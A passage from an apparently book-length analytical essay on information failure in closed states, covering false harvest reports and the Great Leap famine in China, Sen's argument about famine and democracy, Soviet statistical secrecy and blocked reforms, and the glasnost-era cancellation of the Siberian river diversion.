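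The prefecture's own harvest figure was just as unrealistic. Its leaders asked each county for a forecast, and since nobody wanted to give the lowest, the forecasts added up to 15 million tonnes. Two rounds of revision cut the total to 3.6 million, which eight of the nine members of the party's standing committee thought reasonable. The ninth, Zhang Shufan, was responsible for agriculture and expected 1.5 to 2 million. He gave the province both the committee's figure and his own, and lost his post. A later party report put the harvest at 1.6 million tonnes, and Time's *Sowing the Seeds of Famine* puts it at 1 million. Party documents record the state taking about 500,000 tonnes, while Zhang's memoir gives 800,000. Even on the party's figures, the remaining grain would last about four months.

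The national total, the sum of thousands of local reports, overstated the harvest by 88 per cent in 1958 and 59 per cent in 1959, according to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025). Beijing told local officials to collect 80 to 90 per cent of each area's surplus, so areas owed grain from surpluses that did not exist. Between 1957 and 1959, grain output fell by 13 per cent while the amount the state took rose by 40 per cent.

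When deliveries fell short, officials decided that peasants were hiding grain instead of questioning the harvest reports, which were false. The suspicion had some basis, because village leaders had often under-reported their crops in ordinary years. Party workers searched houses, poked iron rods into floors and roofs, and tortured people to make them reveal stores that mostly did not exist.

Everybody in the villages knew what was happening, but almost nobody could safely report it. One commune secretary in Xinyang knew that 100 or 200 people had died in a single day. He set out three times to tell the county but turned back each time, afraid that his superiors would label him a "right deviationist". Xinyang's militia blocked the roads to stop people fleeing, and the secret police acted against those who wrote letters of appeal to the provincial leader. In Hunan, officials plastered mud on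 tree trunks so that China's president, Liu Shaoqi, would not see that starving villagers had eaten the bark. Many city-dwellers had little idea how bad the famine was. Some of the early evidence to reach the outside world came from refugees in Hong Kong. *The Other China* (London and London, 1976) reports interviews with these refugees from 1965 onwards.

### The Lushan meeting

Senior leaders heard of the food shortages before the worst of the famine. In April 1959 Mao circulated a report that about 25 million people in 15 provinces had nothing to eat, and that spring he urged officials to moderate their claims. When the party's leaders met at Lushan in July, they expected to correct some of the excesses of the Great Leap Forward.

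After seeing the villages of his native Hunan, Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements but criticised its exaggerated reports and fanaticism. Mao had the letter printed for the other delegates and then denounced it as an attack on the party. Peng lost his post, and the party accused more than three million officials and party members in a new campaign against "right deviation".

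Lushan came shortly before the state collected grain in October and November, and deaths peaked the following spring. Peng was the only top leader known to have warned of famine, and Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, argue that the government could have taken less grain that autumn if his colleagues had believed him. Zhang Shufan gave the province his honest forecast only weeks after Lushan, when doubting a harvest had become a political offence. That November, officials in one Xinyang county beat a colleague so badly over several days that he died. His offence was a trial scheme that let individual households farm to their own quotas, and he said his superior had ordered it.

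Peng had criticised the policy privately, without publishing anything or appealing to the public. A closed system has to rely on private channels like this, and this one failed because the policy was the leader's own. Mao must have known something of the hunger, given the April report and Peng's letter. He may still have believed that it was local and that the big harvests were real, since officials in every province were telling him so. But after Lushan, any official who might have corrected him had a strong reason to keep quiet.

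### How many people died

Meng and colleagues cite estimates of the death toll ranging from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter. Judith Banister's estimate is 30 million. The Chinese government has given a figure of about 15 million.

The most common estimates of the death toll in China are around 30 million. No complete record of the deaths exists, so demographers estimate how many people died during the famine and subtract the number who would have died anyway. Both quantities are uncertain. Local offices missed many deaths even in normal years, so estimates are higher the more they correct the official records for missing deaths. The assumed normal death rate matters almost as much. China had about 650 million people, so lowering that rate from 11 per thousand to 10 adds around two million famine deaths over three years. Dikötter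 raised earlier estimates after reading reports in party archives, and critics say that he also assumed too low a normal death rate.

### Why fertile regions suffered more

Meng and colleagues found that during the famine, Chinese provinces that grew more grain per head had higher death rates than the others, though one would expect more starvation where land is poor. In ordinary years, the two groups of provinces had about the same death rates.

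Their explanation is that the state fixed each region's delivery in advance, using production figures that were often two years old, and did not reduce it when the harvest failed. The table adapts their example of two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tonnes of food. In the example, the government expects one bad year in five and sets deliveries to divide the average harvest equally.

| Tonnes of grain | Region A (fertile) | Region B (less fertile) | City |
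|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed delivery | 106 taken | 29 taken | 134 received |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest after a 20 per cent fall | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food left in the bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Both regions lose a fifth of their crop, but Region A loses more tonnes because its crop is larger. It must still deliver the same amount from a much smaller harvest, which leaves it with less than it needs, although it still grows the most food. The city's supply does not change.

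The researchers could not rely on output figures from the Leap to test this, so they estimated harvests in 19 provinces from weather, soil, land area and rural population, using a formula fitted to other years. They also found in the 1990 census records of 511 rural counties that places with good growing conditions had unusually few surviving people born in the famine years. The gap between the harvest the state expected and the actual one explained 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths.

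Meng and colleagues base their case partly on a calculation that the countryside kept enough food on average, about 2,329 calories per person per day in 1959, when 804 would have kept people alive. In He and Wu's county records, the average county kept under 165 kilograms of grain per person a year during the famine years, or roughly 1,600 calories a day. That is still twice the survival minimum, but below the 1,871 that Meng and colleagues thought a working population needed. Unequal distribution was therefore probably essential to the mass deaths, though the average food supply exceeded survival needs by less than the higher figure implies.

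False reports by officials may not fully explain the famine, because truthful reports might also have arrived too late. Verifying a harvest took over a year in a vast country with few telephones. Fixed quotas had a sensible purpose, since an official whose quota will not change gains little by misreporting his crop. Exaggerated reports made the famine worse by raising the expected harvest. But letting villages keep more grain when crops failed would have prevented most of the deaths, and village leaders had no safe way to demand it.

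### Ambition and fear

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, asked why some provincial leaders took so much more grain than others. The party's Central Committee had full members and, one rank below, alternate members. The Politburo ranked above both. It had about 20 members, most of whom had joined the revolution early, and *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley 2011) explains that outsiders could hardly hope to enter it. Most full members therefore could not expect to rise further, while alternates could still win a valuable promotion. Kung and Chen found that alternates took about 3 per cent more excess grain than full members and that provinces led by alternates had about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. Rank explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

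Those numbers are now in doubt. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) used a different method, comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, and found a gap in grain collection three times the average gap. That supports the idea, but it comes from one of the same authors, and the precise figure of 16.83 per cent should be disregarded.

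He and Wu have better evidence for a related claim, that officials acted out of fear. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party, then punished about half a million critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. Many were local officials who had questioned grain collection. He and Wu used the number of victims in about 1,400 counties to compare grain collection and deaths before and during the Leap. Officials in counties with more victims exaggerated harvests more. An increase from 55 to 226 victims in a county raised the chance that the state left people too little grain by 11 percentage points, and raised the yearly death rate from about 26 to 28 per thousand.

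That difference is modest, partly because comparing counties can't measure fear they all shared. An official in a county with no victims could still read about the purges in the newspaper. Meng and colleagues compared provinces and found that measures of political zeal, including the 1957 purges, explained little of the famine once they accounted for how much grain a province could grow.

### The retreat of 1960 to 1962

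Zhang Shufan wrote that he eventually got word of the famine in Xinyang to Beijing. In February 1960 the party's supervision committee sent two department chiefs there, and in May they reported 700,000 "abnormal deaths", according to the South China Morning Post. Henan's leader later admitted to more than a million deaths there, about one person in eight.

Beijing began a systematic response only that summer, when a large share of the victims were already dead. It sent recently recruited factory workers back to their villages, cut city rations, and let families cook at home and farm small plots of their own. Another poor harvest followed, because people were weak and had eaten the seed. In 1961 the government released some 30 million tonnes of grain from its reserves and began importing food. It had held much of that grain while people starved, and Zhang remembered that Xinyang's granaries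 were full.

The government retreated partly because of the reports of mass death and partly because the shortage had reached the cities. By mid-1960 Beijing and Tianjin had only days' worth of grain in store, and the government could not ignore hungry factory workers as it had ignored distant villages.

In January 1962 Mao told a conference of some 7,000 officials that without democracy, by which he meant discussion inside the party, the leaders could not know what was happening below. At about that time, according to the South China Morning Post, Liu Shaoqi blamed the famine 30 per cent on nature and 70 per cent on man. The public heard that bad weather and corrupt local officials were to blame. The head of Xinyang received a three-year sentence in 1963. Mao never forgave the leaders who had undone his policy. Liu and Peng died after persecution in the Cultural Revolution, the violent campaign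 that Mao began in 1966.

Even so, the correction lasted. The state's share of the harvest fell from nearly 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent in 1965, no later government revived the extreme policies, and China has had no famine since. Closed states can also prevent famines. *Great Leap Forward*, an encyclopaedia article, records that the same government had averted one along the middle Yangzi in 1956 by sending food in time. But the system had no way to stop a leader committed to a failing policy. Some villages went back to household farming in 1961, but Mao ended it the next year, and it returned only after his death, through local trials.

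### Sen's claim about democracies

Sen argued that famines had occurred under kings, colonial governors, military rulers and one-party states, but never in a functioning democracy with a free press. He gave two reasons. Governments learn from newspapers where people are hungry, and a government that must face voters and a critical press has a motive to act. Sen thought the motive mattered more, because famines are usually cheap to prevent. They seldom threaten more than a tenth of a population, and a government can save most of the people at risk by creating temporary jobs that pay enough to buy food.

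India is a good test because methods for preventing famine were known there long before democracy. In 1880 a British commission drew up the Famine Codes, which told local officials to watch for falling harvests and rising food prices and to open public works and relief centres. Major famines still followed in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943. Perhaps three million people died in the last of these, in Bengal. The wartime government played down the crisis until a Calcutta newspaper printed photographs of the dying.

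Drought destroyed well over a third of the grain harvest in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67. The ruling Congress party lost the state in an election during the crisis, and the new government declared a famine in April 1967. Relief kitchens and grain shipments kept deaths far below those of earlier famines, but the United States supplied much of the grain, and help reached many people late. Jean Drèze, an economist who wrote with Sen on hunger, considered Bihar an ambiguous success.

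Drèze and Sen preferred the example of Maharashtra, in western India. Drought there lasted three years and cut the 1972–73 cereal harvest to less than half of normal. Labourers marched, opposition politicians pressed the state government, and at the peak nearly five million people were working on public projects such as roads and wells. Food per head was lower than in many places that have had famines. One later list of famines nevertheless includes this drought, with 130,000 deaths, so the claim that Maharashtra avoided famine can't mean that nobody died.

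### Newspapers and relief in Indian states

India and China differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle whether open criticism prevents famine. Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, compared 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. All had elections and a mostly independent press, but newspaper circulation varied widely. Their theory assumes that politicians help people only if it wins votes. People in a flooded district can see whether help came, but vulnerable people elsewhere, who may need help next time, learn about it mainly from newspapers. Relief should therefore be greater where more people read newspapers.

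In an Indian state with median newspaper circulation, a 10 per cent fall in food production was associated with a 1 per cent rise in the food that the government distributed. In a state at the 75th percentile of circulation, the rise was 2.28 per cent. Newspapers in local languages accounted for the effect. Those in English and Hindi made no detectable difference, probably because they covered local disasters less and fewer poor people read them. States also responded more where turnout was high and elections were close, and they distributed about 15 per cent more food in election and pre-election years.

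States with many newspaper readers might also have better governments for other reasons. The finding about language makes that less likely, since generally good government should go with newspaper reading in every language. When Besley and Burgess used differences in newspaper ownership to isolate the effect of circulation, they estimated a larger effect. They measured relief, not deaths, so the study supports Sen's mechanism more than his claim that famines never happen in democracies with a free press.

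### Niger, Malawi and ordinary hunger

Malawi had held two multi-party elections before people starved there in 2001 and 2002. Estimates of the deaths range from several hundred to tens of thousands. The government had sold nearly all its grain reserve, and official forecasts had greatly overstated the cassava and sweet potato crops. Newspapers and charities reported hunger for months before the president declared a disaster in February 2002. When food ran short in Niger in 2005, the elected government at first sold cheap grain instead of giving it away, and the president told the BBC that his people looked well fed.

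Sen's defenders can reply that both democracies were young and weak, or that these were food crises and not famines. Either reply may be fair, but, as with Fukushima's regulator, a label applied only after the disaster proves nothing. Besley and Burgess's version of Sen's claim is easier to defend because it treats openness as a matter of degree. Malawi is a difficulty for that version but does not refute it, since the false forecast became public and the government changed course within months, after far fewer deaths than in China.

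Sen himself raised the more troubling objection that, after the famine, China did much better than India at providing basic health care and food. By the 1980s, Chinese people lived about ten years longer than Indians. Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that if India had had China's death rate, 3.9 million fewer Indians would have died each year. At that rate, ordinary deprivation killed more people in India every eight years than the famine had killed in China.

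India's press and voters did little about chronic hunger because a famine is sudden and produces striking photographs, while a child who is underweight every year is not news. Besley and Burgess found that the states that distributed more food and spent more on disasters were not the ones with more poverty, which suggests that the system protected people from sudden shocks but did little about the hunger they lived with all the time.

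## The Soviet Union before Gorbachev: secrecy and blocked reform

Officials in Mao's China could lose their lives for reporting a failed harvest. By the time Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin took over the Soviet Union in October 1964, Soviet officials ran much smaller risks for reporting bad news. Stalin's police had shot demographers or sent them to camps after the 1937 census counted far fewer people than the government expected. Under Brezhnev, a demographer who annoyed the censors usually had an article blocked but kept his job. Many of the country's thousands of trained economists and statisticians knew what was going wrong. Even so, the government corrected very little between 1965 and 1985, as economic growth slowed, shortages spread and men began to die younger.

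### Targets and false reports

The Soviet state owned nearly every factory and shop. Its planning committee, Gosplan, estimated what the economy needed and what it could produce, and the ministries turned those estimates into targets for each factory. Managers earned bonuses for meeting their targets and had little say over their suppliers, their prices or what they made.

Planners judged what a factory could do mainly by what it had already done, so success brought a harder target. The Marxist writer Tony Cliff, in *Russia*, cites an example from the Soviet press. In 1954 the Kornevskii brick plant cut its baking time to 9.8 hours, when the industry average was 12.4. Planners gave it a target of 9.7 hours for 1955. The plant then ran short of raw materials, missed its plan and ranked among the laggards, although it was getting more out of its equipment than plants that had met their targets.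 A sensible manager therefore hid some of his plant's capacity before planners set the target, and had a motive to exaggerate output afterwards.

The economic historian Mark Harrison's *Secrecy and State Capacity* (2017) describes 88 cases of accounting fraud that the Communist Party investigated between the 1940s and the 1960s. Managers had reported output that did not exist and collected bonuses for it, often with the help of local officials. In 54 of the 69 cases whose outcome Harrison lists, nobody received more than a reprimand or a transfer, and only ten cases went to the prosecutor. The party had too few competent managers to get rid of those who cheated. Because it investigated in secret, it could forgive fraud while publicly condemning it, and other managers learned not to take the rules seriously. These cases predate Brezhnev, but his planners still relied on what managers told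 them.

### What secrecy cost

Harrison, who has worked on the Soviet archives for more than two decades, describes a "secrecy/capacity tradeoff" in *Secret Leviathan* (2023). He argues that a little secrecy helps a government to act because it keeps out troublemakers and opportunists. Beyond some point, more secrecy makes the rulers safer but weakens their ability to govern, because officials find it harder to do their jobs. In his account, Soviet leaders went far beyond that point. Between 1930 and 1941 the government and its main economic committee published 3,990 of the 32,415 decrees they issued.

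Secrecy created extra paperwork, which Harrison (2015), in *Costing secrecy*, compares to a tax on every piece of government business. Clerks had to record each person who handled a secret document, from its creation to its destruction, and these records were themselves secret and had to be tracked in the same way. In the files that the KGB, the security police, kept on its management in Soviet Lithuania from 1954 to 1982, Harrison found that 34 per cent existed only to keep track of secret paper. The nearest American figure he could find, for three federal departments in 2010, was 3.1 per cent of costs. The comparison is rough, as Harrison acknowledges. It sets a share of files against a share of spending, in different decades, and the KGB was probably more secretive than civilian ministries. But if the true Soviet figure were only a third as high, it would still be more than three times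 the American one.

Secrecy also caused fear, and Harrison found an unusually clear case of it. In 1947 Stalin introduced long prison terms for officials who disclosed secrets by accident. The location of every labour camp was a secret, so a camp commandant could no longer order food, arrange a rail delivery or draw money from the bank without committing a crime. Officials formed committees, which debated several legal solutions but adopted none. The camps kept running because everyone found ways round the law. The government had also classified the instructions for handling "secret" documents as "top secret", so some of the officials who had to obey them were not allowed to read them.

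The KGB also vetted people for jobs that involved secrets. In 1972, in the Lithuanian city of Panevėžys, it held 128 pieces of compromising evidence against 79 people in senior posts. Only three pieces concerned recent suspicious behaviour. Most of the rest were about family background or events at least twenty years old. Harrison thinks such vetting probably favoured conformists over talented people, though nobody can measure how much talent the state lost.

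The most serious effect of secrecy was that the leaders didn't know what they were spending on defence. The published defence budget for 1980 was 17.1 billion roubles, less than Soviet citizens spent on sugar and sweets. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated 48.7 billion and the CIA 94 billion. Under Brezhnev, most members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, were not allowed to see the real budget. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, complained that his friend and predecessor Yuri Andropov had kept the true economic figures from him.

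When Gorbachev's officials tried to work out total defence spending, they got an implausibly small number. Factories sold weapons to the army far below cost, and the subsidies that covered the difference were scattered through other budgets. One senior party official suggested inventing a figure to publish. Harrison notes that none of the insiders thought defence was bankrupting the country, but they had no reliable figures to support that opinion. Secrecy about technical faults did similar harm at Chernobyl, where the operators did not know how dangerous their control rods could be.

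Anders Åslund (2023), a Swedish economist who reviewed the book, accepts nearly all of this but doubts that even a little secrecy helps a state to govern. He points out that the Nordic countries have had extremely open governments since the eighteenth century, and have the least corruption and the most capable states in the world. This is a good objection, because Harrison gives little evidence that some secrecy is useful. Nordic governments do keep some secrets, such as military plans, so their example doesn't prove that the ideal amount is zero, but it suggests that the amount is very small. The rest of Harrison's theory is unaffected, since his Soviet evidence all concerns extreme secrecy. If secrecy did so little for the state, its main benefit went to the people running it, which makes their motive for keeping secrets clearer.

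### Counting infant deaths

Soviet leaders had boasted about public health for decades, with good reason. By 1960 the country reported a lower infant mortality rate than Italy or Austria, according to a review by Nick Eberstadt in The New York Review of Books. The reported rate kept falling until 1971, when 22.9 of every 1,000 babies born alive died before their first birthday. By 1976 the rate had risen to about 31. In the mid-1970s the Central Statistical Administration stopped publishing the figure.

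In 1967 Brezhnev announced that the average Soviet citizen lived to 70. The statistician Evgenii Andreev later recalled that when his team calculated life expectancy for 1969–70, the result was 69.34. His superiors included 1968, a better year, got 69.5 for the longer period, and rounded it up to 70.

To fill the gap, two specialists abroad, Christopher Davis and Murray Feshbach, collected figures from scattered Soviet publications for *Rising Infant Mortality in the USSR* (1980), estimated the national rate for the missing years and converted it to the Western definition. They found that changes in who was having babies, such as more births in Central Asia or more first-born children, had little effect on the rise. They blamed heavy drinking, repeated abortions, influenza and poor medical care, among other causes. Eberstadt reported Feshbach's estimate that the rate might by then be as high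 as 40 per 1,000, when the rates in Western Europe and the United States were below 13.

Part of the reported rise in infant mortality may not have been real. In an article attached to the CIA's *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"* (1982), a demographer who wrote under the name Maksudov pointed out that the reported rate in Central Asia and the Caucasus had dropped by more than a fifth in 1960, stayed flat for 12 years and then jumped by half in four. Children's health rarely changes like that, but record-keeping can. Maksudov estimated that in the early 1970s about 45 babies in every 1,000 were dying in these regions and that the authorities missed about 30 per cent of the deaths, which would give a reported rate of 31.5. If clerks later began to record every death, the reported rate would rise by 43 per cent, to 45, even if no more babies were dying. After correcting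 for this, Maksudov put the real national rise at 10 to 15 per cent.

Anderson and Silver, in *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union* (1986), went further and argued that the evidence for any real increase after 1971 was weak. They also found that the Soviet definition of a live birth excluded some very premature babies who died in their first week, so their deaths were missing from the infant mortality figures. The World Health Organization's definition includes these babies, and Anderson and Silver calculated that matching it would raise the Soviet rates by 22 to 25 per cent.

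In October 1986 the government published infant mortality rates for the first time in 12 years, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. The last column of the table shows these rates with Anderson and Silver's correction applied.

| Year | Rate published in 1986, per 1,000 births | Rate after the 22–25 per cent correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 24.7 | 30–31 |
| 1980 | 27.3 | 33–34 |
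| 1985 | 26.0 | 32–33 |

If these figures were accurate, Feshbach's figure of 40 was too high, but the Soviet rate was still more than twice the Western one. The released years omit the 1971 low and the mid-1970s peak, so the change looks smoother than it did in the earlier reports.

Better registration can't explain everything. Infant mortality was falling in nearly every other country that kept records, while in the Soviet Union it had at best stopped falling. The CIA estimated that men's life expectancy dropped from 66 years in 1965 to 62 in 1980, mainly because of heart disease in adults, whose deaths are much harder to overlook than those of newborns in remote villages. By hiding the infant figures, the government encouraged foreigners to assume the worst about a rise that may have come largely from better registration. It also kept many of its own doctors and demographers from finding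 out how much of the rise was real.

Soviet experts objected at the time. In 1968 Dmitri Valentei, a Moscow professor and party member, wrote to Kosygin that secrecy was holding back work on population problems. The same year Boris Urlanis managed to publish a newspaper article on men's poor health, titled "Take care of the men!" Top officials in the statistical service and the party could see data that the public couldn't, and the leaders knew more about child deaths than about the defence budget. Yet health spending fell from 6.6 per cent of the national budget around 1965 to 5.2 per cent in 1978, according to a Soviet official quoted by Davis and Feshbach.

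### Ninetyfold or sevenfold

According to official statistics, Soviet national income grew about ninetyfold between 1928 and 1985. Grigory Khanin, an economist, and Vasily Selyunin, a journalist, recalculated the growth and got six- or sevenfold. They published their result in the magazine *Novy Mir* in February 1987, after censorship loosened, but Khanin had been working on the problem since the 1970s.

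The official method counted output in roubles and took too little account of hidden price rises. For example, if a factory sold 1,000 coats a year at 50 roubles each, then changed the buttons, called the coat a new model and got permission to charge 55, its recorded output would grow by 10 per cent even though it made the same number of coats. Khanin relied more on measures that were harder to inflate, such as the amount of electricity and materials that industry used. A moderate exaggeration each year is enough to produce the large gap between the two estimates. Ninetyfold growth over 57 years is about 8 per cent a year, and sixfold or sevenfold growth is a little over 3 per cent.

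CIA economists had long put Soviet growth well below the official rate. Khanin argues in *Whether soviet economy needs to be protected by the crafty figures?* that even the CIA's estimates were too high. Other economists found his calculations hard to reproduce, so his exact figures may be unreliable, but there is little doubt that the official rate overstated growth. The Los Angeles Times' *Cooking the Soviet Books* reported that several Western specialists put growth in 1985 and 1986 at 0.8 per cent a year, against an official rate of more than 3. A government that relied on its own statistics would have thought a reform was working when it wasn't.

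### The reform of 1965

Soviet economists had been allowed to argue about planning, within limits. In September 1962 the party newspaper *Pravda* printed a proposal by Evsei Liberman, a professor in Kharkov, to judge factories by their profits. Nearly all the leading economists joined the debate that followed, according to Baydakov and Mau's *Three attempts at market reform of the Soviet economy*. Supporters said a plan had to respond to demand, and opponents warned the country would slip into capitalism. Nikita Khrushchev, Brezhnev's predecessor, had started the discussion three months after troops crushed a protest over food prices in the city of Novocherkassk.

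Prime Minister Kosygin announced the reform in September 1965. It cut the number of targets that Moscow set for each factory by more than two-thirds. It also judged factories on what they sold instead of what they made, so that managers could no longer succeed by producing goods nobody wanted. Profitable factories could keep some money for bonuses. But the same reform abolished Khrushchev's regional economic councils and brought back the central ministries, which had the most to gain from taking away the factories' new freedom.

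The economy grew by 3.5 to 5.5 per cent a year from 1966 to 1970, which Baydakov and Mau count as an acceleration. It's hard to say how much the reform contributed, because few unreformed enterprises were left for comparison. By the end of 1970 the reform had reached 41,000 of 49,000 industrial enterprises, according to the Russian history site Bibliotekar.ru.

Many of the new rights had little effect in practice. A factory could build up a fund from its profits, but it needed central approval to spend the money because goods were scarce. The government still fixed most prices, so a high profit might only mean that officials had set a generous price. The encyclopaedia article *Kosygin Reforms* records that the ministries brought back compulsory targets for labour productivity and gross output during the 1970s.

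Kosygin blamed Gosplan and the finance ministry for ruining the reform. Brezhnev, according to a family memoir, thought that even very limited economic freedom would "lead to chaos". Gorbachev told the Politburo in 1987 that the reformers had not been thorough or quick enough. According to the encyclopaedia article, most specialists blame the fixed prices, the resistance of officials, and a government that demanded more than the economy could supply. None of these people says that the leaders lacked information.

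A much longer experiment began in 1967 at a chemical plant in Shchekino, south of Moscow. Soviet factories usually kept more workers than they needed, because planners based wage budgets on the number of employees. The Shchekino plant instead received a fixed wage budget for several years and could use the savings from shedding workers to pay the others more. According to *The Shchekino Method* (Nealy, 2025), the plant's director reported within four years that 1,039 of its 6,800 workers had gone and that labour productivity had risen by 226 per cent. The plant also built schools, housing and a hospital. By the mid-1980s more than 11,000 enterprises, with 21 million workers, had adopted some version of the method.

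Nealy uses this history to reject the idea that the Soviet system was too rigid to change. The evidence shows that a closed state could test a method in one place and then spread it, but it is weaker evidence that the method worked as well as the director said. The plant rehired 501 of the released workers to fill other vacancies, and its productivity also depended on new machinery. Nobody randomly chose similar plants to continue as before for comparison. In 1978 the enterprises using the method released 180,000 people out of 15.5 million, just over 1 per cent. The method was a useful improvement that didn't require any ministry to give up control over prices or supplies.

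### The Novosibirsk report

By the early 1980s some of the best Soviet economists were working in Novosibirsk, in Siberia, far from the ministries in Moscow. In 1983 the sociologist Tatyana Zaslavskaya presented a paper there to a closed conference, and the organisers made only a limited number of copies of it.

In the encyclopaedia article *Novosibirsk Report*, Evans explains why the report caused trouble. Stalin had laid down that under socialism the state's way of running the economy suited the technology and the workforce, and that Soviet society had no fundamental conflicts between groups. In the report, Zaslavskaya argued that workers and technology had changed enormously since the 1930s while central management had hardly changed. She warned that without basic reform the system was heading for a crisis. She also said that some groups benefited from the existing arrangements and would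 fight to keep them. In her view, planners treated workers like machines, although many workers wanted more independence. She assumed that reform would take place within socialism.

Someone passed copies of the paper to Western journalists in Moscow, and it became famous abroad. Party officials reprimanded Zaslavskaya and Abel Aganbegyan, the economist who had organised the conference. By later accounts, the KGB collected the remaining copies. Two years later Gorbachev came to power, and Zaslavskaya became one of his advisers.

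Publication abroad gave the report far more readers than a closed conference would have, but few of them were Soviet citizens, and none could vote out the officials it described. Ordinary Soviet citizens could not compare the report with their own experience at work or press the government to answer it. An American critic of airline regulation had needed years to win over Congress, but he could publish his article in his own country.

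### Why knowledge was not enough

Correction broke down at a different step in each of these cases. For the defence budget, it broke down at the first step, because nobody had an accurate total to report. With infant deaths, statisticians noticed the trend and their superiors saw it, but the government took little effective action and hid the evidence that others could have used to check it. Kosygin acted on the economists' criticism, but the ministries undid much of what he had done. The state acted again after Shchekino, but its inflated statistics made the results hard to check. Ignorance explains the failure over the defence budget much better than it explains the other three.

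The exiled Polish philosopher Leszek Kolakowski had offered an explanation ten years before Zaslavskaya. His essay *Revolution and Reform* (Kolakowski, 1973), published in the American magazine *Partisan Review*, opens with the arguments that Soviet-style socialism could not be reformed. In such a system the party is the only employer and controls all investment, so any step towards democracy takes property away from the people in charge. They tolerate experts as advisers but don't let them decide. Lower officials seldom report bad news, because they are responsible for the conditions they describe, and an honest account of failure amounts to a confession. An independent information service would threaten the leadership. Kolakowski added that the rulers' self-deception was not as stupid as it looked. Their lies sometimes harmed the rulers themselves, but they harmed society more and helped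 to keep the rulers in power.

This position closely fits what Harrison later found in the archives, and it agrees with Zaslavskaya's point that some groups gained from the system as it was. But Kolakowski set it out in order to reject it. In the same essay in *Partisan Review*, he called the claim that the system could not be reformed "untrue" and thought that people who preached it were defeatist. He argued that a system is rigid partly because those who live under it believe that it is. He noted that Party officials in Poland had already stopped pretending to know more about medicine than professors of medicine did.

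Kolakowski thought it would be absurd to rely on the rulers' goodwill for reform, and put his hope in gradual pressure from people who refused to accept that nothing could change. This was a fair forecast for Poland, where the Solidarity trade union grew out of strikes in 1980, but in the Soviet Union the decisive push came in 1985 from the general secretary of the party.

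## Glasnost and the end of the Soviet Union

When Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary in March 1985, the Soviet economy was still growing but falling behind the West. The economist Sergei Guriev, in *Gorbachev vs. Deng*, puts Soviet income per head at 38 per cent of the American level in the mid-1970s and 31 per cent in 1989. Gorbachev called his programme of economic and political restructuring perestroika, and in 1986 he added glasnost, or openness, a policy of allowing more publication and criticism. Within six years the Soviet Union changed from a closed system into a fairly open one and then broke up.

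### What Gorbachev wanted from glasnost

Gorbachev wanted better information and allies against officials who resisted change, but he did not set out to end the party's control of politics. He knew how little even senior officials could find out, because Andropov had once refused to show him the budget. In June 1986 he told a group of writers and intellectuals that the party apparatus had broken Khrushchev's neck and would break the new leadership's too. Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him in 1964, after he tried to shift economic power from Moscow to the regions. The American think tank FPRI (2016) argues that Gorbachev turned to political reform largely because the party resisted his efforts to make the economy more efficient. Officials would find newspapers and voters harder to ignore than orders from Moscow.

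Glasnost soon brought out facts that the government had hidden for years, including infant mortality rates in October 1986 and Khanin's recalculation of economic growth in February 1987. Khanin's research had pointed to a slowdown as early as 1973, according to *Fall of the Soviet Economy* (Patterson, 2001). Gosplan kept issuing cheerful forecasts that its own economists didn't believe, because the party required them. The government did not give a full account of Chernobyl until 1991.

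### The Siberian rivers

Soviet planners wanted to divert water from rivers that flow into the Arctic to the dry south. Part of the flow of several northern rivers would go into the Volga and down to the Caspian Sea. Later, a canal about 1,500 miles long would carry water from the Siberian rivers Ob and Irtysh to the Aral Sea in Central Asia. Supporters promised bigger cotton and grain harvests. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Drop Plan to Divert Northern River Flow* reported that critics feared changes in the weather, flooded towns and damage to fishing.

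Scientists had criticised the canal plan long before glasnost. *Building a Soviet Eco-Power while Looking at the Capitalist World* (Coumel, 2019) describes a 1974 meeting at the Academy of Sciences where they pressed the chief engineer for alternatives. One pointed out that the Soviet economy used four times as much water per unit of output as the American one. Another doubted that canals thousands of kilometres long would hold their water. In 1978 the government told the water ministry, which was running the project, to write the feasibility study, and asked an Academy institute to supply the "scientific justification".

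In March 1982 the weekly newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* published *The Idea Is Intriguing, But …* (Perevedentsev, 1982), which argued that modernising the existing irrigation and charging for water would achieve much the same as the project at a fraction of the cost. The party's Central Committee approved it anyway in November 1984.

Meanwhile Aleksandr Yanshin, a vice-president of the Academy, was organising opposition in the research institutes. Two young mathematicians, Lyubov and Mikhail Zelikin, spent several years obtaining and copying some of the study's 140 volumes and checking the calculations. A German student brought them a pocket calculator, which they used to test the forecasts of the Caspian's level. The sea had been rising since the late 1970s, although planners had argued that it needed the extra water.

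Under Gorbachev, writers could campaign against the project in the state press. In March 1986 a deputy head of Gosplan said the country could manage without it for now, and in August a decree stopped the work. Two years later the government broke up the water ministry and created a state committee for nature protection.

The critics had made their main arguments by 1982, so better evidence can't fully explain why the government changed its mind. The country had a new leader, who was worried about the cost and let the critics publish. The Los Angeles Times thought the decision reflected his wishes. Openness helped, but one man had granted it. Cancelling a canal was also easier than most corrections, because it required no new system and nobody had to measure the result. Central Asia's leaders, who had wanted the water, lost the argument, and the Aral Sea kept shrinking.

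### The campaign against alcohol

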